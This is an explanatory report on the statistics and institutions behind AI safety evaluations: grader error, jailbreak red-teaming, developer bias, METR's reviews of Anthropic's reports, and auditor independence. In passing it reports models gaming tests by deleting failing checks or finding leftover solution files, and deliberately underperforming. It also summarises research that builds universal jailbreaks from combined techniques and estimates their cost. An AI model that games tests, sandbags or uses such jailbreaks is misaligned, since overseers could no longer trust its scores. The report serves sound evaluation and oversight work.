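A failure rate below 1% can still allow a lot of harm, because a product used a million times a day could fail nearly 10,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that a product fails less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

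Tests that do find failures have a margin of error too. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed acknowledged uncertainty, but mostly in disclaimers. These benchmarks typically reported a single figure without a confidence interval.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer can make a test look larger by rewording the same requests. If 300 prompts consist of 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the ten wordings always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. The results of real rewordings are only partly correlated, so the correct bound is somewhere in between.

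Even unrelated questions are only a sample of what people might ask. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Safety claims are nearly always about that wider population. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy, so two models can differ significantly on the test itself without differing significantly on similar questions.

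### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a test once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with 60,000 runs of coding agents built from three models. They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) to zero did not remove the variation, because the servers that run a model introduce small numerical differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

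For several agents, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so an update that scores 3 points better may be no better. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points.

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If the tasks were cyberattacks, 52.9% would be the relevant figure, because an attacker can try again. For a business that needs the agent to succeed every time, the relevant figure would be 15.5%.

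Refusals also vary from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. Of the prompts that could get a harmful answer at all, 69% got one within five tries.

Some newer models give much more consistent results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer, and 48 of the tasks got the same score every time. But in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses long tasks in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. This is only one task, chosen to illustrate the problem, but the contrast means that testers have to measure the variation for their own model and tasks.

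When results are as steady as Astra's, extra runs add little, so the money is better spent on extra tasks. NIST suggests a statistical model that separates variation within questions from variation between them. On two sets of reasoning problems, a group of models averaged about 83%. On one set they tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time, while on the other their answers to the same question varied more. A developer may be able to fix a chatbot that always fails on the same few requests, or at least filter those requests out, but failures that could occur on any request are harder to guard against.

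### Wording, faulty tasks and weak elicitation

Yu and colleagues note that safety scores also change with the phrasing of the prompt and the version of the grader. A test that asks each question only one way partly measures the effect of that phrasing. The tester can easily check this by rewording a sample of the questions and seeing how much the score changes.

Faults in the tasks can distort a score in either direction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide by AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, lists ways a model can score well without solving the task. A model might look up the answer online, delete the checks it is failing, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Other faults make a model look less capable than it is. If the target program never starts in 10 of 50 hacking tasks,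 a model that scores 80% has solved every solvable task.

Weak elicitation is more worrying, because it gives false reassurance and leaves no obvious sign. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. Training the model on the task can help, and may also overcome deliberate underperformance, but only for abilities that people can demonstrate. A low score may also reflect refusals, since a model that declines to answer a question about hacking gets no marks even if it knows the answer.

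The International Network recommends that testers split their questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Without this split, if testers try twenty prompts and report the best result, that result will partly reflect luck. The network also wants testers to record the settings they tried and rejected. This record is especially useful for a claim that a model can't do something, because a score of 12% is much more convincing if the testers spent three weeks trying to raise it than if they used the first prompt that ran.

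### Graders that miss failures

A person or, more often, another AI model has to decide whether each answer was harmful. A test can show no failures because the grader missed them.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated grader against human labels. Their team at the safety organisation FAR.AI used an OpenAI model to score each response on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three thresholds. Members of the team also labelled 600 responses by hand. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. For the two weaker models, the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, so the share of jailbreaks missed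 could be higher in a test where nearly all responses go unflagged.

Other graders do much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated graders with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also raised a fair number of false alarms. Three general-purpose models used as graders caught between 6% and 65%.

If a grader misses some failures, a test with no recorded failures gives a weaker upper bound on the true failure rate. With a grader that catches 80% of failures, a system that fails 1.25% of the time will appear to fail 1% of the time, so 299 clean trials bound the true rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. The developer would need 373 clean trials to bound it at 1%.

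| Share of failures the grader catches | Upper bound after 299 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 80% (invented example) | 1.25% |
| 67% (Timm and colleagues, biology) | 1.5% |
| 6% (Gao, worst grader) | 17% |

When a test does find failures, a tester can correct the reported rate in a similar way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that amounts to:

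true failure rate ≈ (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the average error rates Timm and colleagues measured, a flagged rate of 30% implies a true rate of about 37%, while a flagged rate of 3% implies about 0.9%. The flagged rate is therefore too low when the problem is common and too high when it is rare. These corrected rates have their own margin of error, because the grader's error rates come from a limited number of human labels.

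Those error rates may not apply to another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same error rates for several models without justification, because a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety graders with 6,642 human labels of responses to jailbreak attempts and found that, on average, the graders were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The graders had agreed well with people in earlier checks, but those checks did not cover the strange text that some attacks produce.

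In that study, the graders' errors mostly made attacks look more successful than they were. Some attacks use thousands of variations and count as a success if the grader flags any response. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a hundred harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. The study can't show how many real failures graders miss overall, because people labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged. The models tested were also fairly small and old.

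Human labels contain mistakes too. Two of Timm and colleagues' labellers independently judged the same responses, and their agreement score was 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labellers were experts in red-teaming but not in biology or chemistry, so they judged whether an answer was specific and coherent rather than whether it would work.

### When attackers choose the inputs

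The zero-failure bound applies only if the test requests are a random sample of those the system will receive. Testers can roughly achieve this for ordinary customers' requests, but attackers search for a request that works, then reuse or share it. If one prompt in 100,000 gets past a filter, a test with 299 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, yet an attacker who has found it may succeed every time.

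Timm and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They combined known jailbreak techniques in 1,000 random ways, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (1.8%) were universal, compared with 231 of the expert's (46%). For xAI's Grok 4.5, the figures were 63 (6.3%) and 385 (77%).

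A tester who tried only 29 random combinations on Gemini would have had about a 59% chance of finding nothing universal. The formula would then have given a success rate below 10%. That figure would have been correct for random combinations, but badly misleading about how often someone who knew what tends to work would succeed.

A red-team result should therefore state how hard the testers tried, including how many people took part, how much time they had, and what they spent on automated attacks. It should also describe their skill and their access (the public product, or a version with some filters off). A useful report might read: "Four people with experience of jailbreaking spent 200 hours over three weeks on the public product, plus $5,000 on automated attacks, and found no prompt that worked on more than half of our 50 test requests." The numbers are invented, but readers could use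 such a statement to compare the testers with the attackers they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state's intelligence service.

Srivastava similarly treats misuse results as valid only for the level of effort and the system version tested, because the number of attempts depends on the system and its safeguards. Attackers may also move to the tested system if other products become harder to misuse.

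Timm and colleagues express effort in money. They estimate that their random search would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by either method. For each of these two models they give a minimum cost, which an attacker using the same method would probably have to exceed, but they don't conclude that the models are secure.

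This is a much better way to report a clean result, but the search left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. The grader may also have missed some successes. At its average miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, too few to count as universal.

### What makes a method more trustworthy

Official guidance on reliable testing is recent and incomplete. NIST opened a draft, AI 800-2, to public comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), and in August it asked for comments on another, AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026). The International Network's guide, which builds on AI 800-2, recommends that testers run several trials per question, calculate in advance how many questions they need, report uncertainty, and check automated graders against human graders on a representative sample.

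But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of behavioural tendencies and trials with people, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. Much of the evidence in a system card comes from these kinds of evaluation. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to focus particularly on agents next. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on NIST's draft, argue that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should make reliability a main objective.

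Setting the threshold before the test prevents a tester from adjusting it to fit the result. For example, a single failure in 299 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. A developer who had promised a rate below 1% would have to call the claim unresolved. Without that promise, the developer could decide after the test that 2% was acceptable. The International Network also recommends preregistering the work, which includes writing and approving a draft of the report before the testers start working with the model.

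Trying a method on a system with a known flaw is a good way to find out whether the method misses failures. Srivastava applies this to human oversight, which he counts as a safeguard only if somebody has measured it with planted errors and a realistic workload. A company could slip 20 wrong refunds into a normal day's 500 and count how many the reviewer stops.

Developers can test a red team in the same way, by giving it some copies of a model with a planted weakness and some without. If the team finds the weakness in all ten flawed copies, its miss rate is below 26% at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula. If it also clears sound copies 95% of the time, a clean report from it has a likelihood ratio of at least about 3.7 (0.95 ÷ 0.26), which is useful but far from conclusive. This estimate is probably optimistic, because real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

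Human baselines help readers interpret a score. A model that solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks may be more dangerous than that score suggests if professionals with the same time and tools solve only 15%. The baseline also has to be sound, which takes more than a few volunteers working for an afternoon.

Transcripts let other people look for errors that a summary score hides, such as a crashed tool or a refusal that the grader counted as inability. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by the British and American institutes, demonstrates this kind of check on a set of hacking tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that developers should release their logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. Restricting access matters for safety tests because a transcript of a successful jailbreak shows readers how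 to repeat it. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold such details. Timm and colleagues took this approach by publishing abridged examples and giving the full transcripts privately to the companies affected.

Members of the International Network agree that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Replication can change how much weight a result deserves, as it did when Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment depends on the model. A second team that reuses the first team's prompts, software and grader will detect chance variation but may repeat the first team's mistakes. It would learn more by writing its own prompts and having people label a sample of the answers.

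## How much weight should a developer's own assessment carry?

Developers usually know their systems better than anyone else, but the results can also affect their income and reputation. Readers who ignore developers' assessments lose information that nobody else has. How much to discount a finding depends mainly on whether it suits the developer and whether anyone else can check it.

### What developers know

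A developer knows what went into training, what went wrong during it, and how the model behaves inside the company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. An outsider who watched 10,000 decisions would have had about an 81% chance of seeing none blocked.

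Developers also have models that few other people can test. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A developer can test versions without safety training, consult the engineers who built the model, and spend more on computing than most outsiders can.

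A developer's knowledge of its own systems doesn't guarantee that it will find its own mistakes. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* page.

### How bias enters without falsehood

A developer can give a misleading picture without a single false statement, and without meaning to. One way is through the choice of tests to publish. Suppose again that a safe model passes any given test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, so that a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If the developer runs *k* independent tests and publishes only one that the model passed, the ratio becomes:

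likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.05^*k*) ÷ (1 − 0.80^*k*)

If a developer runs five tests and reports only one pass, that report is about 1.5 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one, because an unsafe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one test. If the reader knew that the model had failed the other four, the five results together would be overwhelming evidence that it was unsafe.

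Testers also decide when to stop improving their prompts and tools. A developer has a reason to keep going if it wants to advertise a model's ability, and to stop if it wants to show the model isn't dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24% on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, compared with 21% for the previous Sonnet. But METR had earlier got 51% from that previous model. Anthropic said that differences in infrastructure made its scores and METR's not directly comparable. That may be true, but if Anthropic's setup brought out less than half of what the older model could do, 24% was a poor guide to the limits of the newer one.

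Developers usually set their own thresholds too, and can change them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, especially when researchers have come to understand a danger better. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer revised a threshold for such reasons or because a model was about to cross it.

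Wording and omission are harder to study in AI, because outsiders seldom see everything a developer found. Researchers have measured both in medicine.

### Evidence from medicine

Companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and devices, so researchers can compare these trials with trials that others funded. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that made such comparisons.

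| Outcome | Rate in sponsored studies ÷ rate in other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If half of the independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). The bias therefore seems to come from choices that those checks miss. For example, a company might compare its drug with a badly chosen dose of a rival drug, or write a conclusion that is more favourable than the data support. Heres and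 colleagues (2006) found that 90% of reports on sponsored comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's drug, so which drug looked best depended largely on who had paid for the study.

Leaving out results can have an even larger effect. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) looked up 74 antidepressant trials in the records of the US drug regulator, which had judged 38 positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals had published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought 94% were positive, but the regulator had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

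These studies are a reason to expect bias from AI developers, but we can't use them to estimate how much. Companies may sponsor trials of products that were more likely to work anyway, which would explain some of the difference. The result on harms, the closest to a safety claim, rests on only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. Medicine also has safeguards that AI mostly lacks. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because companies had to register them with the regulator, and nobody has a similar list of the tests that AI developers ran and didn't publish. But outsiders can rerun many AI tests within days of a model's release, while repeating a drug trial can take years.

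### What developers disclose

The Evaluation Cards project collects published test results for thousands of AI models and records who produced them. In its example of a leading model, the developer produced 31% of the results and outsiders produced 69%, although some categories came entirely from the developer or entirely from outsiders. These figures cover only one model and count a ten-minute benchmark the same as a month of red-teaming, so they don't show how much of the important safety evidence comes from developers.

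Only about 3% of scores in the whole collection have complete documentation of the test setup. If the example is at all typical, outsiders must also be documenting their tests badly. The collection covers AI tests in general, so safety tests may be better or worse documented.

Even a well-documented score needs an explanation of what follows from it. Critics complained in 2025 that system cards often left this out. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not meaningfully help novices to create biological threats, but the results of the four biology tests it reported seemed to suggest otherwise. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from these scores to its conclusion, or what scores would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its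 early warning for hacking ability, but didn't say what score would count as dangerous.

OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models made no clear difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. But readers of the system card in April 2025 could not have known this and had to rely on OpenAI's judgment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

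Anthropic has let METR examine some of its arguments in detail, using non-public information. Anthropic could redact METR's reviews and, at least until October 2026, block their publication. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 clearly. Two months later, METR was much more critical of a different argument about the same model.

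#### The February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

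METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons why this was weak evidence:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.
- Five of the 16 had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or thought less of the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of these exchanges.
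- The survey's opening told employees that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards answers that implied low risk.
- People are bad at judging how much AI affects their work. In METR's own trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

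The follow-up shows especially clearly how an assessment can be biased without stating anything false. If three employees had misread the question in a way that made the model look too capable, and three others in a way that made it look not capable enough, contacting only those with worrying answers would have corrected the first three mistakes and left the other three.

METR also objected to the argument built on the survey. It noted that progress could become dangerously fast if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, even though nobody had been fully replaced. It also objected that Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated sooner than those fields.

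In its original review, METR (2026) also found a counting error. Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as a "no", although that person had never directly answered the crucial question.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence.

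Anthropic responded by giving METR more information, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this information meaningful but not sufficient. It also expected Anthropic to revise the report to disclose the missing answer and to specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. METR published a second version of its review, in which it dropped those two objections but kept its main criticisms of the survey and the argument.

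#### The August report

Anthropic's next report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July 2026. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore assess Anthropic's reasoning, but had little chance of finding evidence that Anthropic had left out. According to Mowshowitz, the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that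 the risk was low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and drew on far more internal data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated how much progress was speeding up, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

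The dispute was partly about wording. Anthropic's threshold was the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) On those numbers, Anthropic's statement was true, but many readers would have assumed the figure was well below 2.

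The margin was also far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's estimate from benchmark scores up to October was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That interval includes 2, so the estimate can't show whether the company was above or below it. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based that judgement on the current pace and on the models it expects to have next, so it doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong.

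Outsiders can check only part of METR's finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their AI development too. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

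In both reviews of automated research, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but found faults in how the company presented the evidence. Most of the faults it described made the situation look safer. This suggests giving Anthropic's overall risk ratings some weight and its supporting arguments less. It's harder to judge other developers from these reviews, because a company that invites outsiders to criticise its reports is probably more careful than one that doesn't.

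### When two honest scores disagree

A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's does not by itself prove that the developer exaggerated. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which other models had solved less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%.

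OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with a lot of computing time, and it may have had better software around the model. OpenAI staff said the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's result also seems to have come from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The change in problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set included those 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored 15.5% (45 ÷ 290). The rest of the gap would have to come from differences in the model, computing time or software, or from chance.

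OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. That is a reason to prefer Epoch AI's figure, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Epoch AI's figure was more useful to customers anyway, because it described the product on sale. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, OpenAI's higher score would have been safer to plan around, because it showed what a version of the model could do with more effort.

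Before treating a discrepancy as a sign of bias, a reader should compare the model versions, computing budgets, software and questions used. If the developer hasn't published these details, outsiders can't tell whether the discrepancy comes from bias or from a different setup.

### How far to trust a developer's finding

Findings that make a developer look bad deserve more trust than findings that make it look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports a serious flaw 60% of the time when there is one, and 2% of the time, by mistake, when there isn't. A report of a flaw is 30 times as likely when the flaw exists as when it doesn't (0.60 ÷ 0.02), but a report of no flaw is only 2.45 times as likely when there is no flaw as when there is one (0.98 ÷ 0.40). The second ratio is lower because the developer may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about it.

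In August, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, and that its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk had therefore been too favourable. It had little reason to invent this. A claim that it had fixed such a gap would favour Anthropic, so it should carry less weight until someone tests the fix.

A developer might admit to moderate problems and leave out the worst ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the August report, but only on the assumption that it wasn't doing this. Admitting to a safety problem can also help a developer's business. A claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking, or that AI is doubling a company's rate of progress, may impress investors as well as worry regulators. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when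 METR published its November findings, so even an admission that progress was accelerating was not clearly against the company's interests.

Results that others can reproduce deserve more trust than summaries, whoever wrote them. Outsiders have already checked the part of METR's November assessment that Anthropic left public. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the benchmark scores and got a speed-up of about 1.4, after allowing for a one-off jump from a much larger training run. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him it was right. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, which METR says made it take the finding more seriously.

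To make a result reproducible, a developer has to publish the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the grading method. It should also list every test it ran for the claim, including those it abandoned, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a passed test was the only one run or one of five.

If a developer gives only a summary of a favourable result, readers can reasonably treat it as a sign of what the developer believes. That belief is still evidence, since the developer has seen more than anyone else, but a decision with serious consequences should have other support. METR sought such support for Opus 4.6 by setting Anthropic's survey aside and checking the conclusion against its own tests and the model's record in public use.

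## What makes an outside assessment independent?

An outside assessment can support a decision in ways that a developer's own summary can't, but few outside assessors are completely free of the developer. The developer may choose them, pay them, decide how many days they get with the model, or edit what they publish. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They think evaluators also need the means to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

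### The parts of independence

A reader can check at least eight things separately:

| Part | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Did the developer pick the assessor, and could it pick a different one next time? |
| Payment | Who pays, and could the findings affect the fee or the next contract? |
| Other business | Does the assessor or its parent company also sell things to the developer, or with it? |
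| Personal ties | Do the people doing the work own shares in the developer, or have partners, friends or former colleagues there? |
| Scope | Who decided which systems and risks to examine, and what would count as a bad result? |
| Access | Did the assessor see only the public product, or also versions without safeguards, internal records and staff? |
| Time | How many working days did the assessor get, and what did it leave out as a result? |
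| Publication | Can the developer block, edit or delay the report? |

Payment and other business or personal ties mostly affect an assessor's willingness to report a problem. Limits on scope, access and time make the assessor less likely to find one. If the developer controls publication, readers may never hear about a problem that the assessor found and wanted to report.

Assessors often control some of these parts and not others. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside organisations chose their own test methods and handed over their analyses and raw data. The developer's experts rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports, so the outside organisations had no say in judging how bad the results were.

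Adan and colleagues separate control over the design of an evaluation from control over the computers, funding and model access it needs. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several national institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Across this test, other joint tests and 12 African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had partial independence at most. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can keep testing without a provider's approval. It is still a useful warning that a developer can withdraw free access.

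### One label for eight questions

*R-BED*, the procedure for deployment decisions proposed by Srivastava, puts independence on a four-level scale:

| Level | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line |
| I2 | An independent department of the same organisation that answers to different managers |
| I3 | An outside body whose business doesn't depend on what it finds |

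If a system could do severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava doesn't allow a decision to deploy it to rest on I0 evidence alone. The scale is most helpful for comparing teams inside a company, because it separates I1 teams, which may answer to the manager who wants to launch the product, from I2 teams, which don't.

The four-level scale is less helpful for comparing outsiders. A consultancy that hopes for another contract is external but may depend commercially on the outcome, so it fits none of the levels. The I3 label also leaves out scope, access, time and publication. A university group that spends an afternoon with the public chatbot gets the same I3 as a nonprofit that spends four months inside the company reading training records. The label would be more informative if it included the assessment's limits, such as "I3, but four working days and no access to internal records".

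### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factory pollution in India. In the state of Gujarat, some industrial plants had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, they changed the system in several ways:

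- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no plant could reward or punish its auditor.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which is called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants began to pollute less. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so unusually dishonest auditors can't fully explain the old results.

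These figures show that a regulator would have learned almost nothing from a passing report under the old system. If 59 of every 100 plants broke the limit and auditors reported only seven, at least 52 of the 59 violators (88%) passed. Even if every compliant plant also passed, a compliant plant was at most 1.13 times as likely to pass as a violator (1 ÷ 0.88).

The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks had the largest effect. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because it has a legal limit and a technician can repeat a measurement a few weeks later with the same kind of instrument. A red team's failure to find a jailbreak is much harder to check. AI assessors also tend to be nonprofits whose influence depends on their reputation, so they may have more to lose from a false report than a contractor in Gujarat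 did. We can't use the 80% to predict what the same reforms would do in AI, but the experiment is good evidence that an auditor's report can depend heavily on who hires the auditor and whether anyone checks the report.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, lists several ways to stop developers from paying their own auditors. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. A regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about how well they work.

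### AEF-1, and four days with Astra

AEF-1 is a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internals. They should have enough computing power and time, and should control their methods and how they present the results. They should disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay must not depend on what they find.

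SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, has published how it applies the standard. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its reports which versions it got. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

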